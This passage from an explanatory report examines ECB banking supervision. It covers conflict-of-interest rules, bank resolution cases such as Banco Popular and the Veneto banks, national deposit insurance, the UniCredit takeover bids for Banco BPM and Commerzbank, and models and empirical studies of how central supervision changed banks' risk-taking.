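The rules on accountability do little to protect supervisors from the banks' influence. A supervisor who hopes to work for a bank may treat it leniently, and one who owns its shares would lose money by acting firmly. Article 19 therefore requires a published code of conduct. Under the preamble, the ECB should also assess possible conflicts before former members of the Supervisory Board join a bank they once supervised.

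Members of the board publish declarations of their interests, which the ECB's Ethics Committee checks every year. The committee also advises senior officials who want to take another job. In 2025 it issued 18 opinions to officials involved in supervision, mostly about later jobs. It normally publishes its opinions after six months.

A separate compliance office deals with other staff. In one case in 2025, an employee had resigned and the office temporarily barred them from taking up a new occupation. In six others, it acted while the person was still at the ECB, for example by reassigning tasks, moving the employee to another post or cutting off access to information. Acting early can protect the ECB better than a ban that begins on the employee's last day, because an employee negotiating with a bank no longer sees its files or those of its rivals.

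The office also checks private investments. It found a small number of breaches in 2025, about 55% of them by supervisory staff, and judged none to be intentional or serious. The ECB has extended its ethical principles to the national supervisors through a guideline, but those supervisors have to enforce the rules on their own staff.

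## Where national governments still decide

The ECB can order a bank to raise capital, but it has no budget for rescuing one that fails. National funds insure depositors, and a government may spend its own money to limit the damage when a bank fails. Governments can also obstruct a merger that the ECB has approved.

### Who decides when a bank fails

The process usually starts when the ECB declares a bank "failing or likely to fail". It can do this if the bank no longer meets the conditions of its licence, if its debts exceed its assets, if it cannot pay what it owes, or if any of these will soon be true. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency in Brussels, then decides what happens to the bank.

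The Single Resolution Board (SRB) first asks whether a buyer or new investors could still prevent the failure. If not, it asks whether resolution is in the public interest, meaning that ordinary insolvency would do more harm to depositors, payments or financial stability. If so, the SRB can sell the bank, move its sound parts to a temporary new bank, or turn its debts into capital. The European Commission has 24 hours to approve the plan or object, and some objections also need the Council's agreement. If resolution is not in the public interest, the bank's home state winds it up under national law.

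The two routes differ in who pays. In resolution, shareholders lose their money first, then holders of junior bonds, then other creditors. The Single Resolution Fund, which banks have paid into, can normally cover losses only after owners and creditors have absorbed losses equal to at least 8% of the bank's total liabilities and capital. For a bank with €50 billion of liabilities and capital, that is €4 billion. If its capital and junior bonds come to €2.5 billion, ordinary bondholders and perhaps large depositors must absorb the other €1.5 billion.

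A government that winds up a bank under national law can spare the holders of the bank's ordinary bonds, because EU state aid rules then require only shareholders and junior bondholders to take losses before taxpayers contribute. Governments are strongly tempted to do this where households own the ordinary bonds.

### Banco Popular and the Veneto banks

Two decisions in June 2017 had very different outcomes. Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest bank, had never recovered from its property loans, and that spring depositors began withdrawing their money. On 6 June the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail because it was running out of cash. Overnight the Single Resolution Board wiped out the shareholders and about €2 billion of junior bonds, and sold the bank to Banco Santander for one euro. Branches opened as usual the next morning. Santander raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders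 to absorb the purchase, and the Spanish state paid nothing.

Investors have challenged the decision in court ever since, partly because the SRB had to act on a hurried valuation. Its adviser estimated that Popular was worth between minus €8.2 billion and plus €1.3 billion.

On 23 June the ECB declared two banks in north-eastern Italy, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, failing or likely to fail because they had repeatedly breached their capital requirements. The SRB found that neither bank was important enough to financial stability to justify resolution. Italy wound them up that weekend and sold their sound business to Intesa Sanpaolo, the country's largest domestic lender, also for a token one euro.

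| | Banco Popular | The two Veneto banks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate problem | Lack of cash | Lack of capital |
| SRB's decision | Resolution | Winding-up under Italian law |
| Buyer | Santander, for €1 | Intesa Sanpaolo, for €1 |
| Public money | None | About €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees |
| Ordinary bondholders | Protected by the sale | Protected with the help of state aid |

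The €17 billion often cited in the Veneto case is a ceiling, because the guarantees would cost the state money only if the banks' remaining assets brought in too little. Even so, Italy paid Intesa to take over the sound parts of two banks whose failure, according to the SRB, did not threaten financial stability.

The Commission approved the aid because a disorderly liquidation would have seriously damaged the economy of the Veneto region. The SRB had considered critical services and financial stability instead, so the two decisions did not formally conflict. Together, though, they let Italy avoid European resolution on the grounds that the banks were not important enough, while still treating them as too important for an ordinary bankruptcy. Italy argued in its defence that small savers held many of the bonds and had often not understood the risk. The two banks also left the market, as the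 aid rules require.

A bank that the ECB declares failing or likely to fail may not be insolvent under national law. When ABLV failed in 2018, a Luxembourg court at first refused to wind up its subsidiary there. A state can also bypass the whole procedure by putting capital into a bank that is still solvent, as Italy did in 2017 when it put €5.4 billion into Monte dei Paschi. In 2019 the German states that owned NordLB, together with the savings banks' protection scheme, provided the bank with about €3.6 billion. The Commission accepted that this was not state aid, reasoning that a private investor would have agreed to the same terms.

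### Why deposit insurance is still national

EU law guarantees each depositor up to €100,000 per bank, but each state has its own scheme to honour the guarantee. The schemes collect money from their member banks and had to build up funds worth 0.8% of insured deposits.

Suppose a country has €100 billion of insured deposits and a deposit insurance fund of €0.8 billion. If a bank with €5 billion of insured deposits closes, the fund must repay its customers within seven working days and is €4.2 billion short. It can charge the other banks, borrow, or ask the government for help. It will later recover much of the money, because it ranks ahead of most creditors when the failed bank's assets are sold, but not in time to repay depositors. If 20 such countries pooled their funds, they would have €16 billion available immediately.

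The Commission proposed a common deposit insurance scheme in 2015, but governments have never agreed on it. Germany led the opposition, objecting that sound banks would end up paying for bad loans made under other countries' supervision before 2014. German savings and cooperative banks also have their own schemes to rescue one another, and did not want to pay into a second one.

Banks' holdings of government bonds made it harder to agree on common deposit insurance. If a government's debt problems caused its banks to fail, a common fund could leave banks in other countries bearing part of the loss. In 2019 Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, offered to accept a limited form of European deposit insurance if banks had to hold capital against government bonds. Italy refused because its banks are important buyers of its debt. In 2022 the finance ministers put common insurance aside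 and turned to the rules for handling failing banks.

### A group with money in the wrong country

National deposit insurance gives a state a reason to keep a foreign-owned bank's money within its borders. If the hypothetical Dutch group's Spanish subsidiary fails, Spain's insurance scheme repays the depositors, even if the subsidiary had sent its spare cash to Amsterdam the month before. Spain therefore wants the subsidiary to hold enough capital and cash of its own.

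EU law generally requires this. Each bank in a group must hold enough liquid assets, such as cash and government bonds, to cover the withdrawals expected in a 30-day crisis. Suppose the group has only these two banks:

| | Liquid assets (€ billion) | Expected net withdrawals (€ billion) | Difference (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch parent | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| Spanish subsidiary | 6 | 4 | +2 |
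| Group | 25 | 24 | +1 |

The group as a whole has enough liquidity, but the parent does not. The subsidiary could lend it €1 billion for a year and still have more than it needs. However, a bank may normally lend no more than a quarter of its core capital to one customer or group. If the subsidiary has €1.4 billion of such capital, it can lend the parent only €350 million, and the parent must raise the other €650 million elsewhere, at a cost. Authorities can exempt loans within a group from this limit, but states have used this option differently. The ECB can also waive the separate liquidity requirement across borders under certain conditions. It cannot waive the separate capital requirement across borders, because the law allows this only where parent and subsidiary are in the same state.

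A Dutch banking group could turn its Spanish subsidiary into a branch, which would have no separate capital. Dutch deposit insurance would then cover the Spanish savers, and the Netherlands might not welcome the extra liability. The Spanish scheme would also keep most of what the subsidiary had paid in, since only the last 12 months' contributions move with a bank.

The ECB wants regulators to treat the banking union as a single jurisdiction, in which capital and liquidity move freely within a group, with safeguards for times of stress. It has a good argument on supervision, because it now supervises both the parent and the subsidiary and has no reason to favour either country. Its argument is weaker on who pays if a subsidiary fails. A host state that gives up its own safeguards still has to repay local depositors, and the parent may have no funds left to return.

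These barriers are one reason why banks operate mostly in their own countries. Buch (2026) reports in *Making European banks fit for the future* that around 80% of banks' loan portfolios are invested nationally and only 2% of deposits are held across borders. A bank that lends mostly in one country suffers heavily from a recession there, just when its government is also short of money. Language, tax and insolvency law also discourage banks from expanding abroad, so freeing capital would not by itself create a European market.

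### UniCredit and Banco BPM

A merger can also create a bank that operates in several countries, or a stronger one in a single country. When the ECB vets a buyer, it examines factors such as the buyer's reputation, finances and ability to run the bank. EU law forbids it to consider whether the market needs the merger, so a government that opposes the buyer has to object on other grounds.

In November 2024 UniCredit, Italy's second-largest bank, bid for its domestic rival Banco BPM. The ECB approved the purchase in March 2025. The Italian government then used its "golden power", a legal power to restrict takeovers of strategic companies on national security grounds. In April it told UniCredit to stop most of its business in Russia, to maintain its ratio of loans to deposits in Italy for five years, and to preserve the Italian investments of Anima, a fund manager that Banco BPM was buying.

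The demand about Russia was plausibly connected to security, and the ECB had itself pressed banks to leave the country. The other two looked more like the banking nationalism Véron had described before the crisis, with a government trying to steer credit and savings towards its own economy. In July an Italian court struck down part of the order but upheld the conditions on Russia and Anima. The Commission told Italy that the order might breach EU merger law, under which only the Commission may review large mergers, except where a state has a legitimate interest to protect. UniCredit withdrew its bid on 22 July 2025, blaming the uncertainty the government had created.

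The Italian government was probably not the only reason UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM failed. According to Fidelity's *UniCredit gets ECB approval for Banco BPM buy, to weigh options*, the ECB had taken a negative view of Banco BPM's plan to use favourable capital rules for its purchase of Anima. This made the €1.8 billion acquisition more expensive and gave UniCredit the right to drop its offer. The Commission opened proceedings against Italy over the golden power in November 2025, four months after the bid ended.

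Spain also intervened in a domestic merger. The ECB had cleared BBVA's bid for Banco Sabadell in September 2024, but in June 2025 the Spanish government ordered the two banks to remain separate companies under separate management for at least three years. That postponed most of the savings BBVA hoped for. In October the bid failed because shareholders tendered only about a quarter of Sabadell's shares. They may simply have thought the price too low, so the government's effect on the outcome is hard to measure.

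### UniCredit and Commerzbank

Commerzbank was a harder test for the banking union because the buyer was foreign. The German state had owned part of the bank since rescuing it in the financial crisis. In September 2024 UniCredit bought shares that the state was selling, which, together with a stake it had built quietly, gave it 9% of the bank. The government promptly stopped selling. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called UniCredit's next move "an unfriendly attack", according to Sims and Za's *Germany and UniCredit to talk about Commerzbank amid takeover battle*. By December UniCredit had around 28%, partly through derivatives.

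The ECB allowed UniCredit to hold up to 29.9% of Commerzbank in March 2025, as ANSA reported in *ECB authorizes UniCredit to up Commerzbank stake to 29.9%* (2025). In Germany, a shareholder who reaches 30% must normally offer to buy the other shareholders' shares. UniCredit made a voluntary offer in March 2026, which let it pass that threshold. Friedrich Merz, who had succeeded Scholz as chancellor, accepted that Europe needed large banks but rejected "hostile and aggressive" moves, according to Bloomberg's *Merz Slams ‘Hostile’ Tactics as Commerzbank Rejects Takeover Bid* (2026).

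In June the German government formally refused to exchange its Commerzbank shares. According to the German Finance Agency's *Federal government rejects offer of UniCredit S.p.A. to exchange shares in Commerzbank* (2026), it objected as an investor that the offer contained no adequate premium over the market price. It also wanted, as a matter of policy, an independent Commerzbank that would go on lending to medium-sized German companies and employing people in Frankfurt. With about 13% of the shares, it could not stop other shareholders from selling, and by July UniCredit had secured 47.6%.

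Meanwhile, the ECB continued its examination. An internal document presented to the Supervisory Board in July, described by Canepa, Za and Sims in *ECB leaning towards approving UniCredit's Commerzbank bid, document shows*, gives a rare view of the process. BaFin objected to UniCredit's "aggressive and partially intransparent behaviour" and its weak checks and balances. It also warned that the hostile bid had alienated Commerzbank's managers, staff and unions, and asked for stronger governance and a credible plan to regain their trust.

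ECB officials shared many of these worries. They expected a long and difficult integration, thought UniCredit's plans lacked detail, and questioned its assumption that it could keep a capital ratio of 12.5%. But they saw "no grounds to object". UniCredit was already correcting the faults in its board's work under the ECB's supervision, and its German subsidiary was fixing its controls against money laundering.

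An outsider can't tell how far BaFin's criticism reflected its government's opposition. The ECB had its own leaning, since it has long encouraged cross-border mergers. The document does show that BaFin could put its case to the other supervisors but could not block the purchase alone. Before 2014, BaFin would have made the decision itself.

On 15 October 2026 the ECB allowed UniCredit to raise its stake in Commerzbank above 30%, with no upper limit, as Colliander reported in *Italiensk storbank får ta över tyska Commerzbank* (2026). A month later the European Commission cleared the merger without conditions. It found that the two banks' combined market shares in Germany were moderate except in trade finance, where customers still had enough alternatives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears UniCredit-Commerzbank takeover citing Mittelstand impact* (2026).

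The German government then reached a deal with UniCredit, described in Gulf Times' *UniCredit, Germany reach deal on Commerzbank takeover* (2026). UniCredit will keep its enlarged German business based and listed in Frankfurt and appoint German nationals to its own board. Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil also cited commitments on employees' rights. Germany gave up its demand to name two members of Commerzbank's supervisory board. Il Sole 24 Ore's *UniCredit, German government* reported that government sources had earlier ruled out ever selling the state's shares. UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, wrote that the deal prepared the way for a sale, but Klingbeil did not promise one.

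The last approval arrived by 26 November. UniCredit intends to take charge in January 2027, with Orcel chairing Commerzbank's supervisory board, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Unicredit-CEO soll Aufsichtsratschef bei Commerzbank werden* (2026). A full merger is not expected before 2029 or 2030, as EconoTimes noted in *UniCredit Wins ECB Approval to Take Control of Commerzbank* (2026).

Germany delayed the takeover and won promises that no supervisor had required, but it could not prevent the deal. Italy had done more damage to a purely Italian merger because Italian law let it impose conditions. The Frankfurt promise also limits what the takeover can achieve. As long as the German business remains a separate bank, it needs its own capital and liquid assets, and German schemes insure its depositors. UniCredit has already faced this problem with its subsidiary HypoVereinsbank, which German supervisors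 reportedly pressed during the euro crisis to limit the money it sent to Italy.

### The 2026 debate on completing the banking union

The Commission consulted on the competitiveness of European banks in 2026, which reopened the argument about deposit insurance and trapped capital. In a joint reply in April, the ECB and the euro area's national central banks asked for common deposit insurance, fewer barriers within cross-border groups and better arrangements for failing banks. Buch presented this as a way to increase competition without lowering capital requirements, though some banks would have preferred lower requirements. Parliament also called for common deposit insurance in April.

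The ECB is also concerned about whether a bank would have enough cash after a resolution. Even a bank with enough capital can lose its deposits within days if customers don't trust it yet. Santander could support Popular after buying it, but a much larger bank might find no buyer. UniCredit and Commerzbank together would have more than €1.3 trillion of assets. Under the 8% rule, their owners and creditors would have to absorb about €104 billion of losses before the resolution fund could cover any, and the combined bank could need even more than that in cash.

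Governments have agreed to let the European Stability Mechanism lend the Single Resolution Fund up to €68 billion, which would almost double the fund's resources. This requires a change to the mechanism's treaty, which every member must ratify. Italy's lower house voted against it in December 2023, and the change had not taken effect by June 2026. The ECB also proposes a European public guarantee that would allow central banks to lend to a bank after its resolution. Taxpayers in all the participating states would then share the risk, an objection also raised against common deposit insurance.

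Some states want risks reduced before they agree to common deposit insurance. Their case is now weaker on bad loans, whose share at the large banks ranged only from 0.6% in Latvia to 2.9% in Greece at the end of 2025. The ECB also says riskier banks could pay higher contributions, so that careful banks would not subsidise them. In 2022 ministers put a review of the EU's rules for failing banks ahead of common insurance, and that review is now complete.

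Their case on government bonds is stronger. The bonds still have a zero risk weight, and basing contributions on risk would not help if the formula also treated the bonds as safe. A workable bargain would probably have to exchange common insurance for limits on how much of one government's debt a bank may hold. Each side has so far found the other's demand too burdensome. Highly indebted states fear that limits would raise their borrowing costs at once, while the benefit of common insurance would come only in a future crisis.

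## Whether ECB supervision changed what banks do

The ECB can inspect a bank, order it to hold more capital and fine it, but these powers matter only if they make banks safer. Economists began to model the effects of ECB supervision before it started. Several focused on a weakness of the joint teams, which is that the ECB makes the decisions but gets much of its information from national staff. Later studies compared banks that moved to ECB supervision with banks that stayed under national supervision.

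### When a supervisor prefers not to know

Carletti, Dell’Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, modelled a system in which local supervisors collect information about banks and a central supervisor makes all the decisions. In the model, the central supervisor is tougher, either because domestic banks have less influence over it or because it takes into account more of the damage a bank failure would do. Local supervisors must pass on whatever they find, but they can choose how much effort to put into collecting information.

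A simplified example shows why that choice matters. Suppose a bank is very bad with probability 0.1, middling with probability 0.2 and otherwise sound. Only an inspection can reveal which, and inspecting lowers the local supervisor's payoff by 0.5. Closing a very bad bank raises the payoff by 10, because a later collapse would be far worse. Closing a middling one lowers it by 4, perhaps because people lose their jobs and ministers complain.

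A local supervisor that decides alone will close only a very bad bank. Its expected gain from inspecting is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it inspects. If a central supervisor would close both kinds of bank, the local supervisor's expected gain falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 = −0.3, and it does not inspect. Nobody then learns the bank's condition, so even a very bad bank stays open and fewer banks close under the stricter policy.

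In conference slides with the same title, Carletti, Dell’Ariccia and Marquez (2017) listed several remedies, including multi-country teams, direct collection of information by the centre, and the power to take over supervision of a bank. The table applies versions of these to the example, and adds a subsidy for inspections:

| Change | Local supervisor's result if it inspects | Its result if it does not | Does it inspect? |
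|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 0 | No |
| Foreign colleagues in a mixed team share the blame, which halves its loss on a middling bank to 2 | +0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| The centre pays 0.4 of the inspection cost | +0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| The centre will take over the bank if nobody inspects it, which would cost the local supervisor 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | Yes |
| Outside inspectors discover the bank's condition half the time without local help | −0.3 | +0.1 | No |

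Outside inspectors let the centre learn the truth half the time, but they do not make the local supervisor work harder. If outsiders do the inspection, closing both kinds of bank is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 to the local supervisor, so it can expect half of that, 0.1, from doing nothing. Outsiders therefore replace local effort, and the centre needs enough of them to do the inspections. About 85% of the ECB's inspectors still come from national supervisors.

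Mixed teams can do more, because their members work on the same bank every day. In the example, the local supervisor inspects once its loss on a middling bank falls below 2.5. A foreign colleague can also ask why nobody has opened the property loan files, which makes it harder for the local supervisor to stay ignorant than the example assumes. A subsidy helps too, but only if it covers more than 0.3 of the 0.5 that an inspection costs. In 2015 the Supervisory Board agreed to reimburse national supervisors for inspectors' travel but not their salaries, which may have been too little to persuade them to inspect.

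The problem disappears if local and central supervisors agree that a middling bank should close. Its severity therefore depends on how much their aims differ, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

### How banks respond to a tougher supervisor

The full model by Carletti and colleagues also lets banks choose how much risk to take. A bank invests one euro, of which its owners provide a share k and insured depositors the rest. It chooses the probability q that its investments succeed. A successful portfolio returns R − cq/2, so a safer portfolio earns less, and c determines how much less. If the investments fail, the owners lose only what they put in and the deposit insurer repays the depositors. The owners' expected profit is

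q × (R − cq/2 − (1 − k)) − k

and it is highest when q = (R − (1 − k)) / c. The supervisor also counts the cost to society of a failure, ψ for each euro of deposits, and would choose q = (R + (1 − k)(ψ − 1)) / c.

With R = 3.6, c = 4 and ψ = 1.2, a bank with 20% capital chooses a 70% chance of success, while the supervisor would want 94%. At 60% capital, the bank chooses 80% and the supervisor wants 92%. Real banks have far less capital and fail far less often, but the example illustrates why supervisors care about capital, since owners with more of their own money at stake want a level of risk closer to the one the supervisor wants.

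Because taking over a bank is costly, the supervisor tolerates some extra risk and intervenes only when a bank falls below a minimum standard. Banks with plenty of capital meet the standard because it costs them little. Banks with less capital may prefer to fall short of it, since the supervisor might not find out.

In this model, a central supervisor raises the standard, and some banks that used to comply then find compliance too expensive. The local supervisor has more offenders to find, which makes inspecting more worthwhile, but it also dislikes more of what the central supervisor will do with the findings, which makes inspecting less worthwhile. If the two supervisors disagree strongly enough, the local one inspects less and banks as a whole may take more risk than before. The model therefore implies that moving decisions to Frankfurt could make banks either safer or riskier.

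Colliard (2013) argues in *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* that a mixture of local and central inspections can work better than central inspections alone. Banks can obstruct inspections by making their business more complex, lobbying, or offering jobs to supervisors, and they gain more from doing so when they expect a tougher supervisor. A local supervisor is too lenient because it ignores the losses of foreign creditors, but banks hide less from it. The share of central inspections should be larger when more of the bank's money comes from abroad.

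In Colliard's model, central supervision adds little for the very worst banks, because even a lenient local supervisor would close them. It matters most for banks that only the central supervisor would close, such as one of middling quality. Size, the ECB's best-known test for supervising a bank directly, is a poor guide to where central supervision matters most, because it increases both the benefits and the costs.

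The same model predicts that foreigners will lend more to a bank once its supervisor cares about their losses, which would strengthen the case for central supervision. Only 2% of deposits in the banking union are held across borders, so there is little sign of a large effect so far. But Colliard expected this effect mainly when investors doubt the quality of banks' assets, as they did in 2013. National deposit insurance and trapped capital may also have outweighed it.

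Colliard assumed that the central supervisor could carry out inspections itself, while Carletti and colleagues assumed that it depended entirely on local supervisors. Joint supervisory teams probably fall between the two, as Colliard noted.

Buch (2025), in *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*, cited a theoretical paper by Rafael Repullo to argue that some inconsistency, or "noise", in supervisors' decisions may lead banks to lend more carefully. One plausible reason is that banks take less risk when they cannot predict exactly how much a supervisor will tolerate. But noise also means that two equally sound banks may face different demands, a problem the ECB was supposed to end.

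### Early evidence on lending

Most studies of the ECB's effect compare changes at banks that moved to ECB supervision with changes at banks that did not. If lending fell by 4% in the first group and by 1% in the second, the estimated effect is a fall of 3 percentage points. The estimate is reliable only if lending would have changed equally in both groups without the move. That is a strong assumption, because the ECB took over supervision of the largest banks, and they may have recovered from the crisis differently from smaller ones.

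Some banks reacted before the ECB had taken over. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017) found that banks in the new system cut their lending to improve their capitalisation, according to Colliard. A bank with €5 million of capital and €50 million of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%. If it lets €5 million of company loans run off, the ratio rises to 11.1% without new money from shareholders. Banks had good reason to do this because the comprehensive assessment was approaching. The cut in lending may therefore reflect preparation for the assessment more than the effect of permanent ECB supervision.

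In *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, Altavilla, Boucinha, Peydró and Smets combined records from 15 European credit registers, databases in which banks report their loans to individual borrowers. ECB supervision reduced credit to firms with high credit risk but increased it to firms that had no overdue loans. Both effects were stronger at banks in countries under financial stress. Because ECB-supervised banks are generally larger than nationally supervised ones, the researchers repeated the comparison using only the three smallest ECB-supervised banks and the three largest nationally supervised banks in each country.

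They also found that when the ECB loosened monetary policy, which encourages banks to take more risk, central supervision offset the excessive risk-taking without discouraging the more productive kind. This is some evidence that supervision, which can conflict with monetary policy, can also support it.

Supervisors hoped banks would move their lending from firms in arrears to firms that repay. But a cut in risky lending may not always be an improvement, because a young company with few assets to pledge may be risky and still worth financing.

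### One borrower, two supervisors

In Germany, many companies borrow from both a large bank and a smaller one. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) used this overlap to make a much closer comparison in *Supranational Supervision*. Their data, from the Bundesbank's credit register, covered 2008 to 2017. They studied all 43 German banks that calculated risk weights with their own models. Of these, 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed with the national supervisors.

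If a company's business gets worse, both of its banks should raise their estimates of the risk. A change at only one of them must have another cause. The researchers estimated

risk weight = bank–firm effect + firm–quarter effect + δ × (ECB bank × after the move) + error

The first effect removes anything permanent about the relationship between a bank and a firm, such as a loan that was always well secured. The second removes anything that happens to the firm in a particular quarter. The coefficient δ is then the change at ECB-supervised banks relative to other banks lending to the same firm.

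After banks moved to ECB supervision, the risk weights they reported rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to those other banks reported for the same firm. On a €100 million loan, that adds €7.1 million of risk-weighted assets and, at a capital requirement of 10.5%, about €750,000 of capital. The ECB-supervised banks also raised their estimates of borrowers' probability of default by 4.1% relative to the other banks. Actual losses on the loans did not change in relative terms, so the increases reflected more cautious measurement of risk rather than riskier loans.

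The study also suggests that national supervisors had been too lenient with large banks. Before the move, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks for the same firm, even though their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. After the move, the difference in risk weights disappeared.

Haselmann and colleagues considered two explanations for the leniency. National supervisors who wanted to protect the local economy should have favoured troubled banks, while those serving their own interests, for instance by pleasing banks that could later employ them, should have favoured large ones. The researchers found a clear advantage for large banks and none for troubled banks, so they preferred the second explanation. The evidence for favourable treatment is stronger than the evidence for the motive, because large banks also have more specialists who can defend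 their models, and an honest supervisor with few staff might have lost the argument.

The researchers also tested whether large banks might have become more cautious after 2014 anyway. The effect persisted when they kept only banks with less than €50 billion of assets, and when they left out the seven largest banks. They then compared banks on either side of a made-up threshold of €15 billion, none of which had moved to ECB supervision. They found no effect, as one would expect if ECB supervision rather than size was responsible.

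### Foreign supervisors and lost information

The German data also show that risk weights rose more where the mixed teams included more ECB staff. The ECB was short of staff at first, so teams for smaller significant banks consisted almost entirely of national supervisors. When Haselmann and colleagues left these banks out, the increase in risk weights was 8.4 percentage points instead of 7.1.

A smaller comparison was limited to medium-sized banks that the ECB had put in the same category. For example, a bank with a subsidiary in France had French supervisors on its team, while a similar bank with a subsidiary in the United States did not. Risk weights rose by about 2.2 points more at the banks whose teams had more foreign members, although the share of local staff differed by only about 3%. This comparison includes few banks, and banks that expand within the euro area may differ from those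 that expand elsewhere. Still, the result is in the same direction as that of the larger comparison and suggests that a foreign coordinator alone changes less than a team with foreign members.

Distance from the banks had a cost, however. The researchers measured how well each group's models ranked borrowers, using a score that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a model that puts every future defaulter at the top of the list:

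| Banks | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Under national supervision throughout | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Larger banks that moved to the ECB | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Haselmann and colleagues found that banks' models for estimating default risk improved at nationally supervised banks but became slightly worse at the larger banks supervised by the ECB, mainly for safer borrowers. Estimates of default risk at the ECB's banks also became more alike, and their spread fell by 6% relative to that at nationally supervised banks. They concluded that the ECB treated banks more equally but knew less about them.

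The fall in the score fits the prediction that a tougher central supervisor may receive less information. It does not prove that national supervisors monitored banks less closely, because the score measures the banks' models rather than the supervisors' effort. A supervisor that demands cautious estimates for every borrower also makes those estimates more alike, which could lower the score. The fall was small, and even after the move to ECB supervision, the ECB's banks ranked their borrowers better than the other group did.

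### Where the risky loans went

Higher risk weights make a loan more expensive for the bank. Haselmann and colleagues found that ECB-supervised banks cut lending to the same firm by about 10% relative to nationally supervised banks, or by 14% excluding the smaller ECB-supervised banks. The shift was larger for risky firms and for new loans. It was larger still for risky corporate bonds, and almost all of those held by German banks ended up at nationally supervised ones.

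The 10% is a difference between the two groups of banks, not a 10% fall in lending. Total lending by ECB-supervised banks dropped only slightly, while the other banks expanded theirs considerably. Smaller banks therefore took over only some of the business. Firms that had relied mainly on ECB-supervised banks received less funding than comparable firms, and their sales, investment and employment suffered.

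It is unclear whether moving risky loans from large banks to small ones made the financial system safer. A small bank is easier to close than a large one, so it may be better for the small bank to hold the risky loan. But small banks may be worse at managing such loans, and in Germany they hold more than a third of banking assets. Beck (2025) makes a similar point about cooperation between supervisors in general, which can make banks more stable but also leads them to shift activities to where supervision is lighter. The ECB can partly address this because it oversees the national supervisors of smaller banks and can take over the supervision of a bank that becomes dangerous.

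Germany is also unusual in having many smaller banks ready to take over business from the large ones. In France, where smaller banks hold only 1.5% of banking assets, a company turned down by an ECB-supervised bank has fewer other banks to try. The researchers extended part of their analysis to the whole euro area, using less detailed data on each bank. Large banks whose supervisory teams consisted mostly of outsiders increased risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, by about 3.2 percentage points relative to smaller ECB-supervised banks with more local supervisors. The result was similar in the countries hit hardest by the debt crisis.

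### Why banks have more capital than in 2013

Banks have become much better capitalised since the ECB took over. The aggregate CET1 ratio of the banks in its stress tests rose from 11.1% at the end of 2013 to 16.0% at the end of 2024, according to the ECB's annual report. Their projected ratio after a simulated severe downturn was 3.5 percentage points higher in the 2025 test than in the 2014 test.

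Supervision is only one possible cause of the rise in banks' capital and the fall in bad loans. Stricter international capital rules came into force over the same period and would have applied under national supervisors too. The euro area economy recovered from the debt crisis, and borrowers repaid loans that had looked doubtful. Higher interest rates from 2022 increased what banks earned on their lending. The ECB attributes the most recent rise in capital ratios, from 15.7% to 16.1% in the year to September 2025, mostly to strong retained profits. The IMF noted that capital had edged up while profits rose and bad loans declined.

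Banks also hold far more capital than supervisors ask for. The average CET1 requirement, including guidance, was about 11.2% in 2026, which left a margin of almost five percentage points. Supervision indirectly causes some of this margin, since banks that fall below their requirements may have to stop paying dividends, and banks stay well above them to avoid this. Investors and rating agencies also prefer well-capitalised banks, and high profits make it easy for banks to satisfy them.

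The capital ratio can hide an effect of supervision. A bank with €5 million of capital and €50 million of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. If its supervisor makes it measure risk more cautiously and its risk-weighted assets rise to €55 million, the ratio falls to 9.1%, although its loans and capital are the same. The German study found that the ECB had made banks measure risk more cautiously. The ratio may therefore understate the improvement since 2013.

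It is even harder to tell whether ECB supervision weakened the loop between banks and governments, which was its founders' larger aim. Cuadros-Solas, Salvador and Suárez (2023) found that governments had better credit ratings after their largest banks moved to the ECB, and attributed this to more resilient banks with steadier funding. But governments were recovering from the debt crisis at the same time. Researchers can compare two banks that lend to the same German company, but they cannot compare Spain with an otherwise identical country whose banks stayed under national supervision.

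### What outside reviewers concluded

Reviewers can examine how supervisors work even when they cannot isolate the effect on banks. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017) assessed the first two years positively and proposed no change to the 2013 regulation. The Commission had noticed that banks were increasingly using branches instead of subsidiaries abroad, but considered it too early to say whether ECB supervision was the reason.

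The European Court of Auditors was more critical in its 2023 report on credit risk. It found that the ECB had not raised capital requirements proportionately for banks with higher risks, and had not escalated its measures enough when banks failed to correct weak controls.

The IMF's 2025 review reached a similar view of enforcement but was more favourable overall. Narain, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Euro Area Publication of Financial Sector Assessment Program Documentation*, compared the SSM with the international standards for bank supervision. They called it a highly capable supervisor with excellent risk analysis, and found that it had improved banks' risk management in the areas it had prioritised, such as credit risk and internal models.

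Narain and colleagues also found that more than half of the national supervisors could not meet their own staffing commitments to the system. The ECB could not easily make up the difference, because its Governing Council had decided not to add more staff from 2023, except for new or expanded tasks. The shortage that the auditors described in 2016 therefore persisted. The shortage matters more given the models, because a central supervisor short of its own staff depends on what national supervisors choose to find out.

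Supervisors produced so many findings that it was hard to make sure banks dealt with them. Except on climate risk, the ECB had rarely used its own enforcement tools, although it had begun to escalate more actively. The rare use of these tools could mean that banks usually comply without a threat, but the long-standing faults in banks' risk data suggest that some do not.

The reviewers also criticized how the ECB handles banks' holdings of government bonds. The ECB cannot change the bonds' zero risk weight, but it can demand extra capital from a bank that holds too much of one government's debt. According to Narain and colleagues, it has done so in only a few cases and not systematically. The ECB could therefore do more to weaken the financial link between banks and governments without new legislation, although this could unsettle the bond markets of heavily indebted states.

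Reviews of this kind can show whether a supervisor has the right powers and uses them sensibly, but not how many bank failures it has prevented.

### The banks' complaint

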